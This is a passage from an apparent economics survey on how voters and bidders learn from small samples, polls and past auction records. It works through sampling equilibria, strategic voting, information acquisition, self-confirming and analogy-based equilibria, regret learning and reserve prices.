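Candidates L, M and R stand on the left, in the centre and on the right, and whoever gets the most votes wins. Shares qL, qM and qR of the population are partisans of L, M and R respectively. L's partisans like R least, R's partisans like L least, and M's partisans are indifferent between L and R. Everyone must vote. Each voter first asks two randomly chosen people how they will vote and takes their answers as the true distribution of votes.

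Partisans of M always vote for M. A partisan of L votes for L unless one of the two people she asks supports M and the other supports R. In that case she votes for M, because M and R are tied in her sample, L has no support, and a vote for M seems to keep R out. Partisans of R follow the same rule with L and R swapped.

Let x be M's share of the vote, β the share of L's partisans who vote for M, and γ the share of R's partisans who do. Only partisans of R vote for R, so R's share is qR(1 − γ), and two draws produce one M and one R with probability 2x × qR(1 − γ). In equilibrium:

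β = 2x × qR(1 − γ)

γ = 2x × qL(1 − β)

x = qM + βqL + γqR

Solving the first two equations for β and γ and substituting them into the third gives a single equation for M's share:

x = qM + 4qLqR(x − x² + x³)

Osborne and Rubinstein prove that the model has exactly one equilibrium. If the wings are equal and M's partisans make up a share m of the population, the equation reduces to (1 − m)x² + mx − m = 0.

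Suppose 40 per cent of people are partisans of L, 20 per cent of M and 40 per cent of R. If everyone voted for their favourite, M would come last. But 16 per cent of L's and R's partisans would then find one M voter and one voter for the opposite wing in a sample of two, and switch to M. That would raise M's share to 33 per cent and make such samples more common, so more people would switch. The shares settle when about 24 per cent of each wing's partisans vote for M, who wins with 39 per cent against 30.5 per cent for each rival.

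| M's partisans | M's vote share | Wing partisans who vote for M |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 10% | 9% |
| 5% | 20% | 16% |
| 10% | 28% | 20% |
| 14.3% (one seventh) | 33.3% | 22% |
| 20% | 39% | 24% |
| 33.3% | 50% | 25% |

With equal wings, M wins if his vote share exceeds one third, which happens when his partisans are more than one seventh of the population. The published proof reverses an inequality at this step, but the result is correct. If the wings are unequal, M still needs more than one seventh, but that may not be enough. He always loses to a wing with at least half of the population.

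The three equations also imply that β + γ = 2x(1 − x), which is never more than one half, so at most half of either wing's partisans vote strategically, for someone other than their favourite. If the wings are equal, at most a quarter do. Partisans of the smaller wing vote strategically more often because they meet more opponents. If 30 per cent of voters favour L, 25 per cent M and 45 per cent R, then 31 per cent of L's partisans vote for M, but only 17 per cent of R's do, and M wins with 42 per cent of the vote to R's 37.

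The compromise candidate, M, gets no votes if he has no partisans, because a voter switches to him only after meeting someone who already supports him. But even a small group of partisans can win him many other votes.

M does worse if his own partisans also vote strategically. Suppose half of them prefer L to R, the other half prefer R to L, and each votes for the preferred wing after meeting one person voting for L and one voting for R. If the wings are equal in size, M then wins only if his partisans make up more than 20 per cent of the population, so the example above ends in a three-way tie.

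### Deciding whether to vote

Osborne and Rubinstein also apply sampling to turnout. Suppose there are only two candidates and people may abstain. Someone who asks two others votes only if they support opposite candidates or if both abstain, because only then does her sample show a tie. In an evenly split electorate, the share v who vote satisfies

v = v²/2 + (1 − v)²,

so about 42 per cent vote. If everyone supports the same candidate, 38 per cent still do, so polarization raises turnout only a little. With samples of three, the two figures are about 38 and 32 per cent.

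These figures look realistic for a low-turnout election, but the voters' reasons are less plausible. In the evenly split electorate, 33 of the 42 percentage points of turnout come from people who met two abstainers and concluded that nobody votes. The thesis *Sampling Equilibria* replaces this inference with Bayesian updating and statistical decisions. Turnout is then substantial with any finite sample. If voters have complete information about the game, turnout in a tied election approaches 100 per cent as samples grow.

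### How fragile the centrist's win is

Whether M wins depends on the sample size. A sample of three cannot contain equal numbers of M and R voters and fewer L voters, so no partisan of L switches to M, and M gets only his partisans' votes. With samples of four, a partisan of L switches only after meeting two M voters and two R voters. In the 40–20–40 example, 5 per cent of the partisans of L and R then switch to M, who loses with 24 per cent of the vote. Osborne and Rubinstein limit samples to two or three partly because with larger samples it is less plausible that voters react only to an exact tie.

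The samples must also be random, but a voter's acquaintances tend to share her views. Suppose that, with probability 1/2, each person a voter asks is a fellow partisan, and is otherwise a random member of the population. In the same example, only 6 per cent of wing partisans then vote strategically, and M gets 25 per cent of the vote. M loses whenever this probability, here 1/2, exceeds about 18 per cent.

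Osborne and Rubinstein assume how voters respond to each sample instead of deriving the response from their payoffs. Under an alternative rule they mention, people vote for their favourite unless he is the least popular candidate in their sample. M can then get a third of the vote even in a society with no centrists, split evenly between L and R. If each candidate has a third of the vote, each comes last in a third of samples, so a third of each wing's partisans switch to M and the shares stay the same. With large samples, there are also equilibria in which M gets almost no votes and others in which he gets about half. The outcome therefore depends at least as much on the rule voters follow as on the fact that they sample.

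A voter could instead calculate which ties are likely. Tsang and Larson (2016), in *The Echo Chamber*, simulate 169 voters in a network, each of whom sees her friends' current votes. She adds one to each candidate's count, as if starting from a uniform prior, and treats the resulting shares as the probabilities that any other voter will choose each candidate. She then works out which vote would gain her most by making or breaking a tie. In these simulations, about a quarter of voters vote strategically, and this fraction rises with the number of friends they observe. So Osborne and Rubinstein's voters produce the opposite result because they react only to exact ties.

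Like-minded friends reduce strategic voting in Tsang and Larson's simulations too. They also reduce its considerable benefit, which is that the winner is on average closer to what voters want than under sincere voting. Voters in *A Local-Dominance Theory of Voting Equilibria* (Meir, Lev and Rosenschein, 2014) avoid only votes that are dominated across all the results they consider possible, without assigning probabilities to those results. Simulated elections with such voters also settle quickly and generally choose better winners than sincere voting would.

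### Private information and partial coordination

Myatt assumes that voters are fully rational and use private information to judge which candidate has a chance of winning. He begins with the 1970 election for a New York seat in the US Senate, which the conservative James Buckley won with 39 per cent of the vote. Two liberals, Richard Ottinger and Charles Goodell, got 37 and 24 per cent. Ottinger needed 63.5 per cent of the liberal vote to win but got 60.2 per cent.

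Earlier theories assumed that all voters know how support is distributed. Supporters of the weaker liberal would then desert him completely, in line with Duverger's law, the tendency of elections won by the candidate with the most votes to produce two-party competition. The theories allowed only one other outcome, an exact tie for second place, and neither happened in New York.

In Myatt's model, a voter doesn't know which of two challengers is more popular, but has information equivalent to a private poll of m randomly chosen voters, including herself. Her vote matters only if one of the challengers is a single vote short of beating the status quo. She therefore weighs the ratio of the probabilities of this happening for each challenger against the strength of her preference between them.

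If others vote sincerely, either challenger needs a large lead in popularity to win. A voter whose private poll favours Ottinger then thinks he is much more likely than the other challenger to be on the verge of winning, so she has a strong reason to switch to him. But if others also respond to their private polls, a small lead is enough for either challenger. The two situations in which her vote would count are then so similar that her noisy poll hardly helps her tell them apart, and she has less reason to switch. Myatt calls this negative feedback. If 63.5 per cent is needed and m = 5, voters who expect others to vote sincerely respond nearly twice as strongly to their information as voters do in equilibrium.

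Under Myatt's conditions, there is a single equilibrium, in which voters coordinate only partly and some switch in the wrong direction. More information leads to more strategic voting, and coordination becomes almost complete as m grows.

If a voter's acquaintances are like-minded, m is limited however many of them the voter talks to. If a fifth of the variation in preferences is between communities, local conversations are never more informative than a random sample of five voters. For the same reason, many experts with shared errors are only as informative as a few independent ones. When 60 per cent of voters prefer one challenger, a sample of five identifies him correctly 71 per cent of the time.

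Myatt applies this case to the 1997 British election, using 270 English constituencies where Labour and Liberal Democrat supporters had to coordinate to defeat the Conservatives. He calculates that about 26 per cent of the trailing party's supporters voted strategically, which lost the Conservatives 47 seats. Stephen Fisher had estimated 24.4 per cent from survey data. The close match depends on assuming that communities account for a fifth of the variation. A twentieth would give 36 per cent and 77 seats, and a half would give 15 per cent and 18 seats. Voters' mistakes are better evidence, since roughly half of those whose party came third had expected it to come second.

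### Evidence on samples and strategic votes

*Betting on the underdog* (Fredén, Rheault and Indridason, 2020) reports a laboratory experiment in which some subjects saw the preferences of exactly two others, as Osborne and Rubinstein's voters see two votes. The 96 subjects played 20 elections in groups of six. A vote for the safe party always paid 10. A vote for the underdog paid the voter's private preference for it, a number from 1 to 9, plus 10 if at least five of the six voted for it.

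| What subjects saw | Votes for the underdog |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the others | 20% |
| Two random members of the group | 21% |
| The two most similar, for the three keenest supporters | 43% |
| The two most similar, for the other three | 8% |

The subjects' own preferences explain much of the difference between the last two rows. After allowing for these, Fredén and colleagues estimate that seeing like-minded supporters raised the underdog's support among keen voters by about 14 percentage points. With average support this low, the underdog would hardly ever win, so even the keenest supporter would have earned more by voting for the safe party. Her sample was misleading about the whole group, even though it was accurate about her friends.

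Random samples left the average unchanged, but subjects may still have responded to them. Those who saw two enthusiasts may have moved towards the underdog and those who saw two sceptics away from it, with the two shifts cancelling out. Testing a sampling model would require comparing the votes of people with the same preference who saw different samples.

Field evidence suggests that some voters respond to who can win. In Britain's 2024 election, tactical voting between Labour and the Liberal Democrats increased where voters saw the local race as competitive, according to *The most disproportionate UK election*. This need not conflict with Myatt's prediction of less strategic voting in closer races, which applies only when comparing races in which the trailing candidate is equally far from contention.

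Some voters don't vote strategically even when they know the odds. The research institute IPP finds that many people vote for a third candidate to express a preference, and that this often leads to the defeat of whichever of the top two candidates is closer to their views. Meffert et al. (2011) manipulated polls and coalition signals in experiments during two election campaigns. The theory of strategic voting explained the choices of only a small number of voters, and most votes for a party other than the voter's favourite had other causes. Counting every such vote as a response to information therefore exaggerates the role of sampling.

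### Learning from public polls

Private samples leave voters with different beliefs, whereas a published poll gives them all the same information. Myatt finds that if a public signal is precise enough relative to private ones, voters in his model go from coordinating partially to uniting behind the challenger it favours.

Polls can also reveal what candidates stand for. In *Elections with limited information*, McKelvey and Ordeshook (1985) model two candidates who take positions on a line from left to right. Some voters know these positions. The others know only which candidate is further left, how their own views compare with the rest of the electorate's, and what the polls show.

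Suppose voters' views are evenly spread from 0 to 100 and the candidates stand at 40 and 80. With full information, everyone below the midpoint of 60 votes for the left candidate. If half of voters are informed and the rest at first split evenly, the left candidate gets 55 per cent in the first poll. An uninformed voter can infer that the midpoint is near the point with 55 per cent of voters to its left, and so vote for her if his own view is to the left of that point. When all uninformed voters do so, her share rises to 57.5 per cent in the next poll and 58.75 in the one after, and approaches 60. If only a tenth of voters are informed, her share is just 54 per cent in the fifth poll.

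McKelvey and Ordeshook prove that if any positive share of voters is informed, everyone in equilibrium votes as if fully informed, and the candidates take the position of the median voter in the whole electorate. For this to happen, uninformed voters need enough polls, and they need soft information because they must assume that informed voters vote in their own interest. *Elections with Limited Information* (McKelvey and Ordeshook 1982, working-paper version) describes experiments in which groups of 40 to 50 subjects saw two polls before each election. The results moderately supported the model.

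### Paying to learn about candidates

Polls can carry information about candidates only if someone is informed. A voter can become informed by following the candidates' statements on a few issues. Suppose she agrees with one candidate on 60 per cent of issues and with the other on 40 per cent, but doesn't know which is which. If she hears one candidate's view on one random issue and votes accordingly, she chooses correctly with probability 0.60. Hearing three statements raises this to 0.65, and hearing nine raises it to 0.73.

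Suppose the right result is worth €1,000 to her and a million others vote at random. Her vote is decisive with probability 0.0008, so the first statement is worth about 8 cents, and all nine together are worth 19 cents. If she values the time and attention needed to hear a statement at more than 8 cents, she hears none. Anthony Downs called this rational ignorance in 1957. He concluded that if everyone reasons this way, elections fail to reflect what voters would want if they were informed.

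In *Would Rational Voters Acquire Costly Information?* (2003, published in 2006), Martinelli accepts that each voter learns very little but questions whether the majority must therefore choose badly. In his model, a voter can buy information that makes her right with probability 1/2 + x, at a cost C(x). She buys it until the cost of slightly more accuracy equals the probability that her vote is decisive multiplied by what the right result is worth to her. As the electorate grows, x falls toward zero. The right candidate's average lead is proportional to x times the number of voters, while the random variation in that lead grows with the square root of the number of voters. How reliably the majority chooses well therefore depends on whether x shrinks faster or slower than one over that square root.

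If the right result is worth 1 to each voter, and all of a million voters are undecided beforehand, the probabilities are:

| Cost of information | One voter is right | The majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| x^1.5 | 50.00003% | 50.02% |
| x² | 50.03% | 74% |
| x³ | 50.15% | 99.9% |

As the electorate grows further, the figures in the last column approach 50, 74 and 100 per cent. The majority can therefore choose well even though every voter is nearly ignorant, but only if the first small amount of information costs almost nothing. If the price per unit stays above zero however little a voter buys, nobody in a large enough electorate buys any. The same happens in a model like Gonçalves's, where a voter pays a fixed price for each whole observation. Martinelli replies that people come across political news in everyday life, so the only cost is a little attention. His model also implies that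 large elections are almost always very close. Many are not, which suggests that people follow politics for reasons other than the chance of casting the deciding vote.

The favourable result also requires voters to coordinate. Heese, in *On Political Information and Culture*, returns to Martinelli's model but lets voters initially favour one policy, A. If most people vote for A without informing themselves, A wins by a wide margin even when the other policy, B, is better. A single vote then hardly ever matters, so nobody has much reason to learn. If others learned more, the race would tighten when B was better, and each voter's information would become more valuable. Heese proves that, unless voters start out exactly indifferent, the model has both an equilibrium in which the majority almost always chooses correctly and one in which A almost always wins. A campaign that makes information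 easier to get may not move voters to the better equilibrium, because they must also expect one another to use the information.

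## Bidders who study past auctions

Bidders have more reason than voters to look for information, because a bidder who misjudges her rivals suffers the consequences herself, while a voter's mistake almost never changes who wins. Records of earlier auctions are an obvious source. How much they help depends on the auction's rules and on what the records contain.

### When past bids are worth looking up

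In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a bidder knows that an object is worth €100 to her. If she bids €100, she wins exactly when the highest rival bid is below €100, which is when winning is profitable. If she bids €90, she pays no less when she wins, but she misses a profit whenever the highest rival bid is between €90 and €100. If she bids €110, the only additional auctions she wins are those in which she pays more than €100. Bidding her value is best whatever the others do, so studying past bids doesn't help her choose a bid.

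In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays her own bid. Bidding her full value would earn her nothing, so she has to bid less, and how much less depends on her rivals. If v is her value and G(b) is the probability that the highest rival bid is below b, a bid of b earns her

(v − b) × G(b)

on average. If she raises her bid by a small amount, she pays that much more in the auctions she would have won anyway, which happens with probability G(b). She also wins some extra auctions, each worth v − b, at a rate g(b), the density of G. At the best bid, the two effects balance:

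v − b = G(b)/g(b)

In a first-price auction, a bidder can use past bids to estimate G(b), the probability that a bid of b wins. Suppose she has one rival, whose past bids are uniformly distributed between 0 and c. Then G(b) = b/c, and if she values the item at v, her expected profit is (v − b)b/c. This is highest at b = v/2, whatever c is, as long as v/2 is not above c. Against n such rivals, her best bid is nv/(n + 1), for example three quarters of her value against three rivals. If there are two bidders whose values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and both bid half their value, their bids are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1/2. Bidding half is then each bidder's best response to the other, so this is the Nash equilibrium. The higher of the two values averages 2/3, so the seller receives 1/3 on average.

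### A handful of past bids

An occasional bidder may find only a few comparable auctions. Rezende (2009), in *Playing like an Econometrician*, models a bidder who sees k past bids, assumes bids are spread evenly between two unknown limits, and takes the lowest and highest of those she sees as the limits. With one rival, her best bid is halfway between her value and the lowest bid she has seen, but never more than the highest. Suppose she has seen bids of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.45. If her value is 0.60, she bids 0.35 instead of 0.30. If her value is 1, she bids 0.45 instead of 0.50, because she thinks 0.45 is enough to win. If every bid she has seen exceeds her value, she sees no chance of a profit, and Rezende assumes she bids her full value.

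In equilibrium, the bids that result have the same distribution as the bids in the samples. Rezende calculates their average for two bidders with uniform values:

| Past bids each bidder sees | Average bid |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.235 |
| 3 | 0.268 |
| 10 | 0.266 |
| 20 | 0.256 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.250 |

The lowest bid in a small sample is usually higher than the lowest bid people actually make, so the bidder underestimates her chance of winning with a low bid and bids too much. The highest bid in the sample is usually lower than the highest bid people actually make, which leads bidders with high values to bid too little. With three or more observations, overbidding outweighs underbidding.

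Rezende compares this with an experiment in which 40 subjects bid in pairs for 15 rounds. The experimenter paid them in lottery tickets so that a dislike of risk would not raise their bids. Still, 83 per cent of the 600 bids were above half the bidder's value, and the average bid was 0.345. Learning from small samples would therefore explain the direction of the error but, even with three observations, only about a fifth of its size.

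### A record of winning bids

Auction houses often publish only the price. In a first-price auction the price is the winning bid, so a careless bidder may mistake a list of winning bids for a list of her rival's bids.

Suppose that two bidders with uniform values make this mistake, and that at present everyone bids two thirds of their value. The winning bid is below b only if both values are below 3b/2, which has probability (3b/2)² = 9b²/4. A bidder who reads this as the distribution of her rival's bids maximizes

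(v − b) × 9b²/4.

Setting the derivative to zero gives 2vb − 3b² = 0, so she bids b = 2v/3. Bidders who follow this rule therefore produce records from which the next bidders derive the same rule. The seller receives 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 on average instead of 1/3, although nobody has recorded a false bid. The calculation does not show that bidders who start from another rule will reach this one.

The seller's gain comes from the bidders, who each earn 1/9 on average, compared with 1/6 in Nash equilibrium. A bidder who knew that her rival's bids were uniformly distributed between 0 and 2/3 would bid half her value, as in Nash equilibrium, and earn 1/8 on average.

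She could also correct the recorded distribution. If both bidders behave alike and their values are independent, the winning bid is below b with probability G(b)², so G is the square root of the recorded distribution. Here G(b) = √(9b²/4) = 3b/2, and her best response is to bid v/2. The correction uses soft information, because she has to assume that her rival is like herself.

Even without that assumption, she could discover her error from experience. She thinks she will win with probability v² but wins with probability v, so with a value of 0.5 she expects to win a quarter of the time and wins half the time. Someone who bids once every few years will not notice the difference.

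### Beliefs that experience never contradicts

In a *self-confirming equilibrium*, each player's action is best given her beliefs, and her beliefs agree with everything she observes, but they may be wrong about what she doesn't observe. Bidding by the two-thirds rule is not such an equilibrium if bidders keep track of how often they win.

Esponda (2008), in *Information feedback in first price auctions*, examines what a seller must disclose for bidders' beliefs to be correct. If the seller reveals the two highest bids after each auction, bidders with private values end up with correct beliefs, so Nash equilibrium is a reasonable prediction. If the seller reveals only the highest bid, bids and revenue in every symmetric self-confirming equilibrium of Esponda's model are at least as high as in Nash equilibrium, and may be higher.

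To see why the error goes in one direction, suppose a bidder values an object at €100, always bids €70 and wins half of her auctions. She sees the winning bid when she loses, so she learns how often a higher bid would have won, but when she wins she sees only her own bid. If she believes that the bids she beats are all just under €70, she will not try €60 and will never see evidence against her belief. If she believes that €60 would win almost as often, she will try it and find out. Mistaken beliefs that keep her bids too high can therefore persist, while she discovers the mistake if a belief makes her bid too low.

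She could also learn about low bids from auctions in which her own value, and therefore her bid, was low, but only if her rivals' values are unrelated to hers. Esponda allows values to be affiliated, which means roughly that when one bidder's value is high, the others' are likely to be high too. She then learns little from auctions in which her value was low about the rivals she meets when it is high.

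### Sellers who pool the records

A game can have many self-confirming equilibria, including the Nash equilibrium. Jehiel (2010), in *Manipulative Auction Design*, narrows them down by assuming that bidders adopt the simplest belief consistent with what they see. On eBay, for example, bidders could look up a month's bids for similar objects but not the bidders' characteristics. Because they can't tell one kind of rival from another, they treat all rivals as bidding according to the average. Jehiel calls the result an *analogy-based expectation equilibrium*. Each player sorts situations into classes, knows only the average behaviour in each class, and responds optimally as if behaviour were the same throughout the class. Gonçalves derives the same concept from sequential sampling, as the limit when observations become almost free but players cannot tell some of their opponents' actions apart.

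Suppose a dealer and a collector meet in every auction, and the object is worth about €100 to the dealer and about €60 to the collector. In a second-price auction, the dealer wins and pays about €60. In a first-price auction with labelled records, he would see that collectors never bid more than €60, so he would bid slightly above that.

If the seller removes the labels, half of the bids on record come from other dealers. A bid just above €60 then seems to win only half of the time, so its expected profit is 0.5 × €40 = €20. A bid of €80 seems certain to win and has the same expected profit. In equilibrium, dealers bid between €60 and €80, with an average of €72. The dealer still always wins, so the object goes to the person who values it most, but the seller earns €12 more.

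Jehiel proves that this holds whenever two bidders' values have different distributions. If F₁ and F₂ are these distributions and β(v) is the equilibrium bid, a first-price auction with unlabelled records earns

¼ ∫ (1 + β′(v)) × (F₁(v) − F₂(v))² dv

more than a second-price auction. (For an example like the one above, Jehiel gives a revenue equivalent to €70, but this counts only the 1 in the first bracket and omits β′(v).) With more bidders, pooling can backfire. Two dealers and a collector would drive the price in a second-price auction to about €100, while in a first-price auction with pooled records the collector's low bids would make the dealers less cautious.

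If the seller publishes only winning bids, the record contains no bids from collectors. A dealer who makes the square-root correction then believes that every rival is a dealer and bids nearly €100. Jehiel finds that with this kind of record, a first-price auction between unequal bidders earns the seller more than a second-price auction, however many bidders there are.

A seller can also pool records from different types of auction. Suppose he usually holds auctions in which each bidder's best bid is high and doesn't depend on what the others do, and occasionally holds a first-price auction. If he publishes all the bids together, bidders in the first-price auction think low bids can't win, so they bid close to their values. Jehiel proves that this can earn the seller more than Roger Myerson's optimal auction, which earns the most possible when bidders play a Nash equilibrium.

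This manipulation has a limit, because holding more first-price auctions adds more of their lower bids to the record. The seller cannot extract bidders' full values as long as they may refuse to buy after learning the price. He can come close by hiring enough shill bidders to fill the record with invented bids, which Jehiel sees as an argument for laws against shill bidding.

The evidence for pooling is indirect. Jehiel cites an experiment by Werner Güth and colleagues in which strong and weak bidders behaved more alike than Nash equilibrium predicts. Bidders who ignore differences between rivals would behave this way, but other bidders might too.

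### When the object is worth the same to everyone

So far, each bidder has known what the object is worth to her. In a common-value auction, the object is worth the same to everyone but nobody knows how much, so past bids can matter even in a second-price auction. The most optimistic bidder tends to win, so winning suggests that her estimate was too high. Bidders who overlook this tend to overpay, which is known as the winner's curse.

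Suppose two firms bid for a drilling site in a first-price auction. The site's value is x + y, where one firm has measured x and the other y, and both are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If the rival bids its own measurement y, a bid of b wins when y is below b, and the first firm earns

∫₀ᵇ (x + y − b) dy = xb − b²/2

on average. This is highest at b = x, so each firm bidding its own measurement is an equilibrium.

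The recorded bids are then spread evenly between 0 and 1. A firm that estimates the site's value at x + 1/2 and uses these records as it would in a private-value auction maximizes (x + 1/2 − b)b, so it bids x/2 + 1/4. If x = 0.2, it bids 0.35 and expects to earn 0.35 each time it wins. But it wins only when y is below 0.35, so the site is worth 0.375 on average when it wins, and its average profit is only 0.025. The equilibrium bid of 0.2 wins less often but earns an average of 0.1 per win.

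With x = 0.8, the same firm bids only 0.65, which is too low, and it loses sites worth at least 1.45 to rivals who bid between 0.65 and 0.80. Reducing every bid by a fixed percentage would therefore not correct its mistake. The firm needs records that link each past bid to what the site turned out to be worth, or an understanding of how rivals choose their bids.

*Auction Design with Data-Driven Misspecifications* (Jehiel and Mierendorff, 2022) studies auctions in which some bidders rely on records of past bids and of values observed afterwards, while others are fully rational. Values are private, and the bidders' signals about them may be correlated. Jehiel and Mierendorff prove that no auction format guarantees that the object goes to the bidder who values it most.

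Records can also omit the number of bidders. Lauermann and Speit (2022), in *Bidding in Common-Value Auctions with an Unknown Number of Competitors*, find that winning with a low bid can then be a "winner's blessing". A low bid wins mainly when there are few or no rivals, and winning without rivals gives a bidder no reason to lower their estimate of the object's value.

### Learning by bidding repeatedly

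Someone who bids every day, such as an advertiser buying space on web pages, can build her own record of past auctions. Computer scientists measure how well she learns by her *regret*, which is the profit she would have made by always making the single bid that was best in hindsight, minus the profit she made. If her regret grows more slowly than the number of auctions T, her average regret per auction approaches zero.

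If a bidder's value stays the same and the highest rival bid comes from the same distribution each time, how fast her regret grows depends on what she sees after each auction.

- *The highest rival bid, always.* After t auctions, she can estimate the chance of winning with any bid to within about 1/√t, so the bid that looks best costs her about that much. Adding up 1/√t over T auctions gives about 2√T, so her regret grows like √T.
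- *The winning bid.* After a loss, she knows the highest rival bid. After a win, she knows only that it was lower than hers. In both cases she can tell how any bid above her own would have done. She should therefore always place the lowest bid that might still be the best one. This lowest bid only rises over time, so she knows how every remaining candidate would have done in all past auctions. Her regret again grows like √T, apart from a logarithmic factor.
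- *Only whether she won.* She now has to try out different bids. If she tests K evenly spaced bids with a standard method, the testing costs her about √(KT) and the gaps between the bids about T/K. With K = T^(1/3), her regret grows like T^(2/3).

After a million auctions, ignoring constant factors, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000, or 0.1 and 1 per cent of the number of auctions. For a bidder who experiments with low bids, publishing the winning bid is therefore almost as useful as publishing every bid. The bidder in the self-confirming equilibrium doesn't experiment, so her mistake can last.

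These rates assume that rivals' behaviour stays the same. If all bidders learn and each one's average regret goes to zero, their joint record of bids approaches a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a distribution over combinations of bids from which no bidder would gain by switching to one fixed bid. Such a distribution can be far from Nash equilibrium.

Suppose two bidders both value an object at 1. In Nash equilibrium, both bid 1 and the seller receives 1. Now suppose that they always place identical bids, with a coin toss deciding the winner. The bid x varies from auction to auction, and the probability that it is at most x is

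F(x) = 1/[e(1 − x)] for x between 0 and 1 − 1/e.

The average bid is 1 − 2/e, or about 0.26, so each bidder earns half of 2/e, which is 1/e, or about 0.37. A bidder who always bid b instead would win with probability F(b) and earn (1 − b)F(b), which is also 1/e, so neither bidder has any regret. Yet the seller receives about a quarter of the Nash price. Either bidder could nearly double her profit by always bidding slightly more than the other, but regret compares her results only with fixed bids. Low regret alone does not rule out such a pattern, and whether learners end up in one depends on their method.

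Noti reports that in an earlier auction experiment, subjects' choices were only partly consistent with minimizing regret. Estimates of their values that assumed low regret were at least as accurate as estimates that assumed Nash equilibrium, but not significantly better. A method that assumed only that people are more likely to make choices with lower regret was significantly more accurate than both.

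### Laboratory auctions with different feedback

In *Individual Behavior of First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions*, Neugebauer and Selten (2002) tested the same three kinds of feedback. At the University of Bari, 174 subjects each bid in 100 auctions against computerized rivals. The object was always worth 100 to the subject, and each rival bid was a random number between 0 and 100. With four rivals, the best bid was 80.

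| What subjects learned after each auction | Average bid with five bidders | Subjects who overbid on average, all group sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Only whether they had won | 76.9 | 41% |
| The winning bid | 85.8 | 75% |
| The highest rival bid, always | 74.3 | 48% |

First bids did not differ significantly among the three groups, and three quarters of subjects began below the best bid. Differences developed during play and were significant with five or more bidders but not with three or four.

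Esponda's theory also predicts higher bids when bidders see only the winning bid, but it cannot explain this result. Neugebauer and Selten told their subjects how the computer chose its bids, so the subjects had no wrong beliefs for the feedback to leave uncorrected. The pattern came from how subjects reacted to the last auction. In the group that saw the winning bid, subjects raised their bid after 65 per cent of losses and lowered it after 59 per cent of wins. A loser saw what bid would have won, but a winner could not see how much she had overpaid. Both explanations may apply outside the laboratory, where bidders do not know the distribution of rival bids.

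Other experiments have similar results. Ockenfels and Selten find that sellers in first-price auctions earn less when bidders also see the losing bids. Neugebauer and Perote find that bids agree with the risk-neutral Nash equilibrium when subjects receive no information about prices, but change significantly when they do.

A seller who wants high bids thus seems to do best by publishing only the winning bid, but if the same bidders return with the same values, they can also learn about one another as individuals. Bergemann and Hörner analyse repeated first-price auctions in which bidders learn only whether they won. In equilibrium, the winner of the first auction lowers his bids over time, while the losers keep theirs constant because they expect his to fall.

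### Firms learning to bid in a new market

Doraszelski, Lewis and Pakes (2017), in *Just starting out*, follow firms that had to learn to bid in a real market. Power stations in Britain provide frequency response, which means they stand ready to adjust their output at short notice to keep the electricity grid stable. Until November 2005, the grid operator, National Grid, paid them a fixed price of about £1.70 per megawatt-hour. After that, each station set its own price every month, and National Grid paid that price to the stations it used. National Grid published all the bids, but when the new system began, firms had no earlier bids to study.

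From November 2005 to February 2007, the average price rose from £3.10 to £7.20. Firms made very different bids and changed them often. Drax, the largest firm, hired a trader for this market in 2006, and within a year its revenue there had more than tripled. The price then fell to £4.80 by May 2009 as rivals undercut one another. When Drax raised its bid for two months at the end of 2007, no other firm followed, and it lowered the bid again. From June 2009 to October 2011, the price stayed between £4.30 and £5.10.

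Doraszelski and colleagues compared Nash equilibrium with *fictitious play*, in which a firm expects its rivals to bid as they have in the past. In the versions compared here, firms also learn from the data how sensitive National Grid is to prices. The table shows the average error in predicting the monthly price, in pounds per megawatt-hour.

| Firms' expectations about rivals | March 2007 to May 2009 | June 2009 to October 2011 |
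|---|---|---|
| Rivals will repeat last month's bids | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| All past months are equally likely to recur | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.42 | 0.17 |

While the price was falling, the best predictions came from assuming that firms paid most attention to recent bids, which makes sense because old bids are a poor guide in a changing market. Once prices had settled, Nash equilibrium did about as well. This is weaker evidence for equilibrium than it looks, because Doraszelski and colleagues estimated the firms' costs by assuming that bids in that last period were right on average. They also left the first period out of the comparison, because none of these models explains firms that experiment.

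Prices took three and a half to four years of monthly bidding to stabilise, although every firm could see every bid. Small incentives may have slowed the firms down. Over the six years, the ten largest firms' bids were typically 15 to 20 per cent away from the best bids in hindsight, but this cost each firm only 0.5 to 8 per cent of its profit.

### Sellers who learn from bids

Sellers study past bids too, mainly to set a reserve price, the lowest bid they will accept. Take a second-price auction with two bidders whose values are uniform between 0 and 1. With a reserve of r, one bidder alone is above it with probability 2r(1 − r) and pays r. Both are above it with probability (1 − r)², and the winner then pays (1 + 2r)/3 on average. The seller's revenue is

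2r²(1 − r) + (1 − r)²(1 + 2r)/3,

which is highest at r = 1/2, where it is 5/12, compared with 1/3 without a reserve. The best reserve is the price he would charge a single customer, and bids in a second-price auction equal values, so he can calculate it from past bids as he would from a survey.

Bidders who expect to return have a reason to spoil this calculation. Suppose a bidder with value v faces one rival, whose bid is uniform between 0 and 1, in a second-price auction without a reserve. With probability k, she later returns as the only bidder, and the seller sets the reserve at her earlier bid b. She earns

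vb − b²/2 + k(v − b)

on average, and her best bid is v − k. With k = 0.1 and a value of 0.8, she bids 0.7. The second-price auction has lost its main advantage, which was that she could ignore everything except her own value.

The seller might try to correct for her shading by adding 0.1 to her bid. But if a bid of 0.7 leads to a reserve of 0.8, she gains nothing later by shading and misses some profitable wins now. She therefore goes back to bidding 0.8, the seller asks for 0.9, and she refuses. He does better by committing to use her bid unadjusted. He can also set each bidder's reserve from other bidders' bids, the same solution as for survey respondents who will later be customers. If he uses the average of n bidders' bids, she shades by at most k/n.

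In a first-price auction, everyone bids below their value, so the seller has to infer values from bids. He can do this by rearranging the condition for the best bid to v = b + G(b)/g(b). If bidders are in the Nash equilibrium, their bids are spread evenly from 0 to 1/2, so G(b)/g(b) equals b and he correctly infers that each value is twice the bid. But if they have learned from winning bids alone and bid two thirds of their value, he will still double their bids and overestimate every value by a third. He would then set a reserve price of 2/3 instead of 1/2. In a second-price auction, this would earn him 0.38 instead of 0.42, both less than the 0.44 he already receives.

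Bergemann, Brooks and Morris derive lower and upper bounds on bids and revenue in first-price auctions that hold for any private information bidders might have. The bounds help to infer values from winning bids with fewer assumptions about what bidders know. But they still assume that bidders are in equilibrium, so they do not cover bidders who have misread the record of past auctions.

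## Where learning from samples converges

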